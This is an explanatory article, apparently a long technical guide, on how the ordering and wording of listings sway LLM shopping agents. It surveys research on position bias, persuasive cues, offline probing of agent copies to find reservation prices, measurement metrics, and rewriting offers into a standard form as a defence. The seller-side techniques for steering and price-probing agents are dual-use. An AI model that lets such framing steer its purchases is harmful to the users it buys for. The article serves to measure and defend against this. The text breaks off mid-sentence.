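# Making an AI agent's choices independent of how offers are presented

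## Framing, offline copies and the two ways a seller can profit from an agent

An AI shopping agent is a program that uses a large language model to compare offers and buy, book or select one on a person's behalf. The person states a need, and the agent chooses from listings that sellers write and platforms arrange. Sellers and platforms therefore have some freedom in how they present the same goods.

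Suppose a customer wants over-ear headphones with noise cancellation, and the agent sees two listings. Both products cost $129.99 and have 4.4 stars from 4,400 ratings, and their specifications match, including 30 hours of battery life. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave seven language models choices of this kind. When the products were identical and neither listing had an extra sentence, every model almost always chose the first one, so swapping the listings changed which one it bought.

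Wording can have a similar effect. In another test, one headphone listing ended with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which mean the same thing. With the order balanced, GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) picked the "keep" headphones in 72% of trials when prices were equal. It preferred them until they cost 22.3% more than the others, or about $29 more on a $130 pair. This premium was 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for Llama-3.3-70B.

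### Offers, frames and invariance

An *offer* is a good or service the agent can accept, including its price and conditions but not its description. A *frame* is any feature of the presentation that leaves the offers unchanged, such as order, wording, units or gain and loss phrasing. In the headphone example, the order and the choice between "keep" and "returns" are part of the frame. The price is part of the offer, so a headphone at $140 is a different offer from the same headphone at $130.

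People react to frames too. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. The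 wording moves the reference point. They also argued that a rational preference should not reverse with the frame, just as the relative height of two mountains should not reverse when the viewer moves.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, write c(A, f) for what a decision-maker picks from a set of alternatives A under a frame f. Standard choice theory has only the set A. The frame is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but affects the choice anyway, such as the order of candidates on a ballot or the option that a retailer marks as the default. One of their examples is a buyer who goes down a list and takes the first item whose value passes some threshold. If two items on the list pass, their order decides which one the buyer takes, even though the buyer's values are stable.

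An agent has *framing invariance* if c(A, f) = c(A, g) for every A and any two frames f and g in a stated set F. Salant and Rubinstein also define C(A), the set of everything the decision-maker picks from A under at least one frame. An outsider who could see the choices but not the frames would observe C(A). An agent is invariant exactly when C(A) has a single member for every A.

A claim that an agent's choices are invariant to framing means little without a list of the frames it covers, because an agent can ignore the order of offers completely and still be swayed by "9 out of 10 buyers keep it". Invariance also doesn't make a choice good, since an agent that always buys the most expensive offer is perfectly invariant.

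Salant and Rubinstein warn that information a rational chooser would use does not count as a frame. "Recommended by audio experts" could be evidence of quality, so an agent that gives it some weight is not obviously making a mistake. For sentences of that sort, Buecheler and colleagues treat the price premium as a mixture of information and presentation. They attribute it to presentation alone only for pairs like "keep" and "returns". Order can also be informative. An agent that ignored first place would lose useful evidence on a platform that ranks by customer satisfaction, though first place means nothing if the platform shuffles its listings. Whoever builds the agent has to settle such cases before choosing a defence, because a defence that removes a frame will remove information just as readily.

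### Why an agent's answers vary

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the prompt to compute a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called temperature. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this for the next token.

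Suppose the agent must answer "Left" or "Right", no other token is likely, and the scores are 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "Left" 73% of the time. At 0.7, the setting that Buecheler and colleagues used, it does so 81% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Reordering the listings changes the prompt, which changes the scores, so framing affects the probabilities. Many current models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token in that chain is another random draw, and a different word early on can lead to a different purchase.

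Setting the temperature to zero does not quite remove the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes what remains mainly to changes in server load. Computers round when they add numbers of different sizes, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. The same prompt therefore gets slightly different scores at busy and quiet times, which is enough to change the answer when two options nearly tie. Some models do not let the caller lower the temperature at all. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that the model silently ignores.

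Salant and Rubinstein's c(A, f) is a single choice. For an agent of this kind, it is more accurate to assign a probability to each offer in A and to define invariance as these probabilities staying the same when the frame changes. Two different answers under two frames are weak evidence of a framing effect on their own, since chance can also produce them.

### What a seller can learn from a copy

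A shopkeeper cannot show a customer one price tag, note the reaction, wipe the customer's memory and try another. Researchers have the same problem with people, so they often give each version to a different group, as Tversky and Kahneman did. They can then compare the groups' choices, but they cannot learn what any one person would have chosen under the other wording.

The cleaner experiment is possible with an AI agent. Anyone with access to the same model can start a copy, show it an offer, record the answer, discard the conversation and start again. The new copy remembers nothing unless the tester supplies the history. Buecheler and colleagues tested most of their sentences with six pairs of products, eight price gaps and 24 repetitions of each combination, or 1,152 queries per sentence. Their main audit ran to 113,472 queries, far more than a human shopper would answer.

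It is also cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A query with 300 tokens of prompt and 500 of reasoning and answer would cost a little over two cents, so a run of 1,152 queries would cost about $26 and the whole audit roughly $2,500.

An *offline preference map* is a record of what an agent prefers and how much it will pay, built by querying copies of the agent outside any real transaction. The logs of the headphone audit are in effect such a map, although the audit was meant to measure sellers' influence.

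The most valuable entry on such a map is the agent's *reservation price*, the highest price it accepts when the offer's other terms stay fixed. In principle, the seller can find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. If the seller believes the range is $50 to $250, it first offers the product to a copy at $150, then at $200 if the copy accepts or $100 if it declines. Eight offers narrow the range to less than a dollar, provided the agent always responds to the same offer in the same way. If the responses are partly random, the seller has to repeat each offer and look for the price at which the acceptance rate drops to, say, one half. Even 24 repetitions near that price leave a standard error of about ten percentage points in the acceptance rate.

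(The 22.3% in the opening example is not a reservation price. It is the premium over a matching rival at which GPT-4o became as likely to pick one as the other, and Buecheler and colleagues caution against reading it as willingness to pay.)

A map of a copy is useful to a seller only to the extent that the live agent behaves like the copy. *Transfer* is the accuracy with which an offline preference map predicts the live agent's choices, and it can fail for several reasons. The live agent may have private instructions from its user, such as a budget. The provider may also update the model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested in a simulated shop, switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top row when Google replaced the preview version with the official release. The setting may differ too. Claude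 Sonnet 4.6 took the first of two identical headphones, but in *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) it picked the first of two neutrally described software tools in only 21% of trials, so a seller who used a map of one task to sell in the other would have bid for the wrong slot.

### Steering by frame and pricing by knowledge

A seller with a good map can make money from it in two quite different ways.

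One is *steering by frame*. The seller leaves the offer alone and looks for the presentation f under which c(A, f) is the seller's own product. Experiments on shopping agents, among them those of Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, leave little doubt that there is something here to exploit. Allouah and colleagues tried it from the seller's side. They recorded what a buying agent chose in 200 trials with shuffled positions, gave the resulting market shares to a second model, and had it rewrite the description of one product without inventing features. On average the product gained between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points of market share, depending on the buying agent. The average hides a lot: three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, and the best one added 23.6 points. (A rewrite can also bring out a real feature that the old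 text buried, so not all of the gain need be framing in the strict sense.)

Sellers have long steered human customers. In *Contracts with Framing*, Salant and Siegel (2018) describe frames as inputs that don't affect the payoff and that buyers encounter only at the point of sale. They expect the extra appeal a frame gives an offer to be temporary, but an agent that pays within seconds will have bought before it wears off.

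The other way is *pricing by knowledge*, in which the seller leaves the frame alone and sets the price just under the most the agent will pay. Economists call the extreme case, where each buyer pays the most they would have paid, first-degree price discrimination. A seller can approach it by bargaining during the sale. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that the best seller strategy among language models was to open far above cost and come down in measured steps, so that different buyers paid different prices. Buyers who conceded quickly revealed how much they valued the item. With an offline map, the seller can do this probing on copies of the agent beforehand, without losing a sale when a copy refuses.

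The live conversation can also reveal how much a buyer would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave buyer agents a description of a consumer but no budget, and had them talk to a seller's agent about headphones. Each description was written to match an assigned valuation between $50 and $500. Another model then estimated from the transcript what the buyer would pay. Its estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the assigned valuations and missed by $48 on average. This shows that a model can recover the intended valuation from a transcript, but not what the agents would actually have paid.

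In Salant and Rubinstein's notation, steering varies the frame f and holds the set of offers A fixed. Pricing by knowledge changes A, because a new price makes a new offer. Framing invariance does not restrict changes to A, so an agent that accepts $149 under every possible frame is invariant and will still pay $149.

The two methods also harm different people. Suppose the headphones cost the seller $90 and sell for $130. If better wording lifts the seller's share from 50% to 72% against an identical rival, the expected profit per shopper rises from $20 to $28.80. The rival loses, since the customer gets equivalent goods at the same price. (If the steered product is worse, the customer loses as well.) If the seller instead learns that this agent would pay up to $150 and charges that, the customer pays the extra $20. This only works where no close substitute is on sale at $130, so such knowledge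 is worth most to sellers of things that are hard to compare. A seller can also combine the two methods, because a frame that makes an agent tolerate a premium of 22.3% lets the seller charge a higher price.

Anyone who sends an agent to market would like protection from both framing and offline copies, but the two aims may conflict. The usual defences make the agent's choice c(A, f) depend less on the frame f. But a seller often cannot predict which frame the live agent will see, for instance because the platform shuffles its listings. If the agent is sensitive to frames, tests on an offline copy then give the seller only a rough estimate of its reservation price, and the seller has to price somewhat lower to be confident of a sale. A defence that removes this sensitivity may make the estimate more accurate and so let the seller charge closer to the reservation price.

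Defending an agent against framing may also make no difference to how well a seller can predict it. A seller who writes the listing knows its wording and can query copies with it, so the agent's sensitivity to wording never made it harder for that seller to predict. Much of an agent's unpredictability could also come from random sampling, model updates or the user's private instructions, which a defence against framing need not affect. Whether a defended agent pays more depends on how much each of these factors contributes.

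## Measuring how much presentation changes the agent's choices

Before choosing a defence, the builder of a shopping agent has to list the differences in presentation that shouldn't affect the agent's choices, which is the harder step, and measure how much they affect those choices now.

### Which descriptions are equivalent

A program can check some entries on the list. It reads each presentation into a table of fields such as product, price, rating and delivery date, then sorts the rows. If two presentations give the same table, they differ only in order. When the units differ, the program has to convert them before comparing, for example by turning 88% into 4.4 out of 5. It also has to reject "about a day" as a match for 30 hours. Some of these changes may be harmless. Buecheler and colleagues found that changing a rating's scale, or replacing a percentage with a fraction, earned the seller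 practically no price premium from GPT-4o.

Whether two wordings give the same information is a matter of judgement. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" are equivalent only if every buyer either keeps or returns the product, and even then a shopper might wonder why the seller mentions returns. Endorsements are harder to judge. With GPT-4o, "Recommended by audio experts" offset a price premium of 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on coffee machines. When Buecheler and colleagues changed the experts to suit coffee machines, the premium rose to 21.6%. A shopper who took the endorsement as evidence would behave the same way. But the agent could not check that the experts existed, so part of the 19.8% may still be an error.

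Even a test designed to compare equivalent wordings can fail to make them equivalent. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine voting for option A or option B. In the "individual" wording, the model survives if it chooses A, but dies if it chooses B and fewer than half of all people do the same. In the "group" wording, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Each model answered each wording 20 times. The models chose B in 70 of 1,640 answers (4.3%) under the individual wording and in 1,128 of 1,640 (68.8%) under the group wording. The share of answers choosing B rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral's three models, but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's three.

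Wang and Zhang call the wordings logically equivalent and support this with a table of who survives in each case, but the table contains more than the prompts do. The individual wording states that A is safe, while the group wording leaves the reader to infer that A-voters survive when A wins. The group wording also leaves out an exact tie, which the table treats as a win for B. A tie among all of humanity is too unlikely to worry about, but a missing guarantee of survival could reasonably affect a choice.

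A deeper problem is that the best vote depends on how other people vote. Suppose a voter wants to live, would like others to live too, and assumes that everyone has read the same text. The individual wording makes A look like the obvious choice, so this voter expects A to win, in which case voting for B means dying without saving anyone. The group wording makes a majority for B seem likelier, and if B is going to win, voting for it is safe and makes that majority more secure. Both expectations would have matched the models' answers. The wording is therefore evidence about how others will vote, and a consistent chooser could switch votes because of it. The experiment shows that wording has an enormous effect on these models, but not that they violated framing invariance.

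A builder can avoid much of this trouble by filling in the table of outcomes from each description separately, using only what the text states, and marking every cell that needs an inference. Descriptions that give the same table with no inferences go into a strict set, where any systematic change in the agent's choices is an error. Contested descriptions should be scored separately, because a combined score would be hard to interpret.

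### Flip rate, noise floor and shift in share

Write p_f(a) for the probability that the agent picks offer a under frame f. The *shift in choice share* between frames f and g is

Δ(a) = p_f(a) − p_g(a).

For Wang and Zhang's option B it is 68.8 − 4.3 = 64.5 percentage points.

The *flip rate* compares single answers instead. The tester takes n sets of offers, asks for one choice from each set under f and one under g, and translates each answer from a position back into an offer:

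flip rate = (number of sets where the two choices differ) / n.

The translation is easy to forget. An agent that answers "Left" both before and after the tester swaps two listings has chosen a different listing each time.

The *noise floor* is the same calculation with an identical prompt both times. If the answers are independent draws, the expected flip rate F and noise floor N for one set of offers are

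F = 1 − Σ p_f(a) p_g(a)

N = 1 − ½ Σ [p_f(a)² + p_g(a)²]

where the sums run over the offers and N averages the noise under the two frames. Subtracting gives

F − N = ½ Σ [p_f(a) − p_g(a)]².

With only two offers, this is simply Δ². An invented example with two offers, X and Y, shows why the subtraction matters.

| Pair of offers | Picks X under f | Picks X under g | Flip rate | Noise floor | Flip rate minus noise floor |
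|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite, no framing effect | 98% | 98% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0 |
| Tie, no framing effect | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Clear favourite, moderate framing effect | 95% | 65% | 36.5% | 27.5% | 9 points |
| Tie, strong framing effect | 90% | 10% | 82% | 18% | 64 points |

Ranking agents by flip rate can misidentify which one is more affected by presentation. An agent that tosses a coin between two equally good offers has a flip rate of 50%, even though presentation has no effect on it, while an agent that drops its favourite in nearly a third of cases because of the wording has a flip rate of only 36.5%.

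The subtracted figure is the square of the shift in share, so a ten-point shift adds only one point to the flip rate, too little for a small test to detect. Comparing the shares directly works better for small effects. A tester needs about 400 answers under each frame to detect a ten-point shift near an even split four times out of five, at the 5% significance level. At a little over two cents a query, those 800 answers cost roughly $18 for one pair of offers.

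Near-ties also inflate flip rates because a small bias changes choices more when the offers are otherwise close. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, one frame adds 0.5 to X's lead in the model's scores and the other subtracts 0.5. If X and Y otherwise tie, the agent picks X 62% of the time under the first frame and 38% under the second. If X starts with a lead of 3, those figures are 97% and 92%. The same bias therefore shifts X's share by 24 points in the first case and 5 in the second. As a result, a test made up of matched products exaggerates how often an agent will flip in an ordinary shop, while a test full of obvious winners makes a biased agent look safe.

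### Pricing a cue

When a cue already wins nearly every choice, its share has no room left to rise. Buecheler and colleagues get around this ceiling by raising the price of the product that carries the cue until the agent picks it only half the time. Let S(g) be the share of choices that go to this product when it costs a proportion g more than its twin, averaged over both orders and over which twin carries the cue. The *price-equivalent* of the cue is

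PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ },

the smallest premium at which the share falls to one half. In practice they test eight premiums from 0% to 26% and draw a straight line between the two on either side of the crossing. If the share were 60% at a premium of 12% and 40% at 18%, the price-equivalent would be 15%.

At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for six different cues. The price-equivalents of those cues ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, a difference that the shares of choices don't show. The two measures can also rank cues in opposite orders. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of choices at equal prices but had a price-equivalent of only 1.6%, while the "keep" wording won 72% and had a price-equivalent of 22.3%. A seller who wants to charge more cares about the price-equivalent.

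It is a poor way to compare models, however, because it depends on how much a model cares about price as well as on how strongly the cue attracts it. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose the dearer one 1% of the time and Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, did so 44% of the time. Nova Micro then kept choosing some products with a cue at more than double the price. That looks like extreme gullibility, but much of it is indifference to money. (A buyer should worry about that too, for different reasons.)

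The figures are also imprecise. Values for strong cues varied by up to about eight percentage points across four phrasings of the same task, and Buecheler and colleagues treat anything below 3% as too small for the method to resolve.

### What the tests of shopping agents found

ACES is the simulated shop in which an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched the row the model favoured. It shows an agent eight products and randomises their positions, prices and badges. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. The increase was only half as large in the top left corner, so the model was not simply favouring whichever product came first.

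The designers then fitted a model in which each feature adds to a product's score and the logarithm of its price subtracts from it. If a badge adds β to the score and the price coefficient is −γ, the seller can raise the price by a proportion

m = exp(β/γ) − 1

before the badge's advantage disappears. For Claude Sonnet 4 and the "Overall Pick" badge, β was 1.060 and γ was 1.623, so m is 92%. The badge was worth 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A badge may carry information, but position in this shop was random, and moving from the second row to the first was still worth roughly a doubling of the price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

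That seems at first to conflict with the audit by Buecheler and colleagues, where first place was worth at most 3.2% on the models that respond to price. The difference is probably due to the task. Their two products were identical apart from price, so even a small price gap stood out, while an agent in ACES had to weigh eight products that differed in many ways. An estimate of what position is worth applies only to the test that produced it, so the 3.2% should not reassure a builder whose agent will face long, messy lists.

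In ACES, newer agents do better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but they still have position biases. These biases differ between providers and persist when the agent reads a plain text list instead of a web page. In the text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position did not help much.

Cherep and colleagues used a different set-up, ABxLab, in which software edits a shop's web pages before the agent reads them. The agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and must put one of the products in the cart. They tested each of 17 models on 50 pairs of products. The software added one of ten persuasive sentences to the first page or the second, or added none. Including some further experiments, they ran over 80,000 trials.

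The results fit the argument about near-ties. When the products differed in rating and price as they would in a real shop, viewing order had a statistically significant effect on only four of the 17 models. When ratings were equal, it significantly affected 13, usually favouring the product the agent saw second. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the disadvantage of being seen first grew from 2 percentage points to 10.5 with equal ratings, and to 47.4 when prices were equal too. The effect didn't grow for every model; GPT-5 went from favouring the first product by 16.7 points to showing no clear effect.

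Thirty people also made 50 choices each with unmatched products. A persuasive sentence raised their chance of choosing a product by 9.9 points. On the same products, eight models reacted more than people did (Claude Sonnet 4 the most, at 37.2 points) and nine reacted less. Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured is therefore too strong for these sentences. The largest gap between agents and people is in how they respond to ratings, but preferring well-rated products is not a framing error. A higher rating raised the chance of choosing a product by 81.2 points for OpenAI's o4 Mini and 5 points for people.

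Some of the ten sentences also change more than presentation. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which had the second-largest effect on average, changes the offer itself, as do free shipping and a ban on returns. The most effective sentence, which named the product as a top pick of the review site Wirecutter, is partly information about the product. ABxLab is therefore better evidence about the effects of order than about those of wording.

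An agent may also read about products on third-party pages. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) presents FramingBench, a test in which agents rank products after reading comparison articles. It applies 19 techniques from advertising and communication research across 10 kinds of product, without changing the specifications. All seven models changed their rankings, including GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model in ABxLab. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases, but the size of the effect depends on how often that product came first without the technique. The articles may again not be equivalent, because a reviewer's tone can convey a judgement that the specifications do not. Still, anyone who can publish articles can easily steer an agent that repeats the judgement of whichever article it finds.

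### How a test can mislead

Testers usually show every pair in both orders and average the results. This cancels slot bias in the total, but the agent still has it. Llama-3.1-8B took the first product in about 97% of the trials that Buecheler and colleagues ran. With balanced orders, an agent like this picks each product about half the time, which looks like indifference. Averaging slot bias across items can also hide the effect of order. An agent that always takes the first slot for headphones and the last slot for kettles has no slot bias on average, but its choice changes on every item when the order is reversed.

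*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses 27 runs in which a model chose between a model-written text and a rival text. Position decided the choice for between 8% and 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. In one case, this made Llama 3.1 70B seem to favour its own product descriptions 19.5 percentage points less than those of other models. Position had decided 72% of the choices about its own descriptions but only 26% of the others. When the orders are balanced, choices decided by position split evenly regardless of the texts, which pulls the average towards 50%. Among the choices that position did not decide, the gap was 1.9 points in favour of the model's own text. A builder should therefore keep the answers for each item and count the items where the choice changes with the order.

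An agent's choices can also vary between runs of the same test. In the same collection, GPT-3.5 judged the same film summaries in two runs on one day, and chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. A tester who ran one frame in the morning and another in the afternoon could mistake this kind of difference for a framing effect. Mixing the frames at random within a single run guards against this. The test should also use the live agent's settings, because Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found position effects mostly at lower reasoning effort. It should use the live agent's instructions too, because the persuasive sentences lost nearly all their effect when Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user distrusts expert recommendations.

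Some apparent flips come from the software that reads the answers. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), laptop recommendations seemed to improve by 16.9 percentage points when the model answered with a number instead of free text. But the software had found a product in only 75% of the free-text answers, and it could fail to match even "Dell XPS 13" to the catalogue. Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from requests with at least one answer the software could not read.

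The measured shift also depends on how refusals are counted. In Wang and Zhang's experiment, the Claude models gave 280 answers to each wording. Under the individual wording, 210 answers chose A, none chose B and 70 were refusals or otherwise unusable. Under the group wording, none chose A, 200 chose B and 80 were unusable. The shift towards B is 71.4 percentage points with the unusable answers included in the total and 100 without them. For a shopping agent, a refusal usually means the customer gets nothing, so it makes sense to treat "no purchase" as one more option and count a change from buying to refusing as a flip.

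## Rewriting offers into a standard form

The most direct way to stop presentation from affecting an agent's choices is to hide it from the model that chooses. A program rewrites every offer into a *standard form*, which mathematicians call canonicalization, and the model sees only the result. If equivalent descriptions always end up in the same form, neither wording nor order can affect the choice. However, real listings are hard to convert this consistently, and the form itself can favour one offer over another.

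### Building the form

The builder should choose the fields to suit the customer's need before the agent reads any listing. Otherwise a seller could add a row to the comparison just by mentioning an unusual feature. Letting the agent look up details as it goes is also risky. Wadi and Ma ran a simulation in which eight language models shopped for coffee and had to request each piece of information separately. According to Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, models with a vaguely worded goal chose the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions when requests were free. When each request carried a simulated cost of $10, they did so in only 29%, and they often didn't request the package weight. If the form already includes the unit price, the agent doesn't have to ask for it.

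The next step is to extract a value for each field and convert it to a common unit. Here are two invented descriptions of the same headphones:

| Field | First description | Second description | Standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $129.99 with free delivery | $120 plus $9.99 delivery | $129.99 in total |
| Rating | 4.4 out of 5 | 8.8 out of 10 | 4.4 out of 5 |
| Battery | 30 hours | 1,800 minutes | 30 hours |
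| Returns | 9 out of 10 buyers keep it | 1 out of 10 buyers returns it | 10% returned |
| (none) | World-class sound | A commuter's best friend | (dropped) |

The standard form removes sales language because each field accepts only a number, a date or an entry from a fixed list. If a listing leaves something out, the field is marked "not stated" instead of being filled with a guess. A free-text field would let the sales language back in. Shopify, a platform for online shops, already serves its catalogue to shopping agents in fixed fields. But in Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, the data a tester gave the models still included a one-line summary and three listed features for each product, along with the price and rating.

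The program then has to put the offers in a fixed order, for instance by total price. Sorting determines which offer benefits from slot bias but doesn't remove the bias, so an agent that favours the first slot will now favour the cheapest offer. The program also needs a rule for breaking ties, which matters most when two offers have identical entries in every field. The model's input is then the same whichever seller comes first, so the tie-break alone decides who gets the sale. Alphabetical order would give shops a reason to choose names like AAA Audio. A safer rule is to sort tied offers by a number computed from the product's identifier and a secret key, since sellers can't choose a name to suit a key they don't know.

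Finally, the model chooses from the form alone. An agent that goes back to the original page to check a detail will read the sales language, so any such check has to go through the extraction step again.

### A neutral-looking form can pick the winner

Suppose a customer wants a subscription and the agent finds three plans. Plan A costs $11 a month plus $24 for setup, plan B costs $150 a year, and plan C costs $0.45 a day. The plans have different billing periods and one has a setup fee, so the program has to convert the prices before comparing them. There are several sensible ways to do this.

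| Standard form | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total over one year | $156 | $150 | $164.25 | B |
| Total over two years | $288 | $300 | $328.50 | A |
| Monthly rate without setup | $11 | $12.50 | $13.69 | A |
| Due on the first day | $35 | $150 | $0.45 | C |

The form in each row makes the choice completely independent of how the offers are framed, but each of the three plans wins under at least one form. Whoever designs the form can therefore determine which plan is bought, perhaps without noticing.

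Comparing the plans by cost per year, which seems the obvious choice, strongly favors plan B. If B charges for whole years and gives no refunds, it is cheapest only for a customer who needs the service for about twelve months. Plan C is cheapest for up to about eight months, and plan A is cheapest from nine to eleven months and for anything longer than twelve.

The horizon should therefore come from the customer. If the customer is unsure, the program can use an expected cost. Let q be the chance that the customer leaves after one year, and suppose they otherwise stay for two. Plan A's expected cost is 156q + 288(1 − q) and plan B's is 150q + 300(1 − q), so B is cheaper on average only if q is above two thirds. If the customer can't estimate q even roughly, the agent should report that the choice of plan depends on how long they stay.

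Price comparisons have a right answer once the horizon is known, but the right choice on taste depends on the customer. A standard form can make one model's choices consistent across descriptions, but it can't supply preferences the customer hasn't specified, and the model will fill those in. In the Shopify test, three Claude models received the same 20 coffees in the same fields, with no request beyond the words "coffee beans". Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 picked a medium roast 48 times out of 50.

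### Why the guarantee is exact

Write N(d) for the form that the program produces from a description d of a set of offers. Suppose that N(d) = N(d′) whenever d and d′ describe the same offers. The model sees only N(d), so the probability that it picks offer a satisfies

p_d(a) = p_d′(a) for every offer a.

The shift in choice share is exactly zero, and the flip rate equals the noise floor. This argument holds for any model, however biased.

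The guarantee covers only the differences that N removes. If the program converts hours to minutes but has no rule for "a day and a quarter", an offer that uses that phrase gets a different form from the same offer stated in hours.

*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) studies the same construction for geometric data, and its definition has a second condition, that the standard form must itself be one of the equivalent descriptions. Without this condition, a program that turned every listing into the word "headphones" would qualify, and the agent's choices would be invariant but useless. In a shop, the condition means that the standard form must describe the same offer and keep everything that matters to the customer.

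A program that rewrites offers into a standard form can fail by *splitting* (giving different forms to descriptions of the same offer) or by *merging* (giving the same form to different offers). Splitting brings back the framing effect. Merging is harder to notice because it makes the agent look more consistent.

### When a language model fills in the form

Real listings are mostly prose, and the obvious tool for turning prose into fields is another language model. Using one removes the exact guarantee, because a listing's wording can also affect the fields that model extracts.

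If two descriptions of the same offers produce different standard forms in a share e of cases, any offer's choice share can shift by at most e, because in all other cases the model that chooses sees the same text. This bound can be large even when individual fields rarely differ. Suppose the agent compares ten offers with eight fields each, and two descriptions of an offer produce the same value for any given field 99.5% of the time, independently of the other fields. All 80 fields then match in only 67% of cases. Most of the mismatches won't change the purchase, but the bound allows a shift of up to 33 percentage points.

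Qian, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ETC-Bench*, directly tested whether language models give identical outputs for equivalent inputs, using speech transcripts instead of offers. They collected 1,098 pairs of sentences that transcribe the same speech differently, such as "2 eggs" and "two eggs". The models standardised each sentence in a separate session, and succeeded on a pair if the two outputs were identical and kept enough of the original meaning. Without written rules, three models succeeded on an average of 3.5%, 4.6% and 13.9% of pairs across 12 languages. With a rulebook that set a standard form for each kind of variation, such as digits for quantities, they succeeded on 43.3%, 43.8% and 68.8%.

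Filling in a price is easier than this task, because here a single difference anywhere in a sentence counted as a failure and many pairs involved names that only sound alike. But even with the rulebook, the best model scored only 74.4% on numerical expressions. A builder should at least write down the exact target form for every field, since otherwise a model may write "2" in one session and "two" in the next. Qian and colleagues also found that a conventional clean-up program made some Bengali and Hindi pairs identical by stripping out marks that carry meaning.

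Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested the whole procedure on complaints about US financial firms. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote 18,000 of these versions in one plain, polite style and decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing. The gap in outcomes between education levels shrank by 94% and the gap between social classes by 87%. The decisions remained about as sensitive to the facts as before.

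Yet individual decisions did not become more stable. Two versions of the same complaint could still lead to different outcomes, presumably because the standardised texts were similar but not identical. Measuring only the average effect of each style would have made the defence look successful. The defence also did not work for a second decision model, for which two of the gaps reversed. Every rewriting prompt included an instruction to keep the facts the same, but two outside models that audited a sample of the rewrites flagged important factual changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them.

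The language model should therefore do as little as possible. Ordinary code can read any structured data that the seller or platform supplies, and it should do all the arithmetic and sorting. Where there is only prose, the model should read each listing separately, so that neighbouring offers can't influence what it extracts. It should also copy the passage behind each value, so that the code can check that a number in the form occurs in the listing.

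The builder can then test for both kinds of failure. Twenty rewordings of one offer should all give the same form, and any extra forms are splits. Changing one fact, such as the length of the warranty, should change the form, and if it doesn't, the program has merged two different offers.

### Rewriting works better than an instruction

Rewriting offers takes more work than telling the model to ignore framing. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison of the two approaches. Its benchmark, FRAMEBENCH-HPS, has 240 invented scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The "gain" wording gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the "loss" wording gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario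 also has a neutral wording, and all three wordings appear at four probability levels, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

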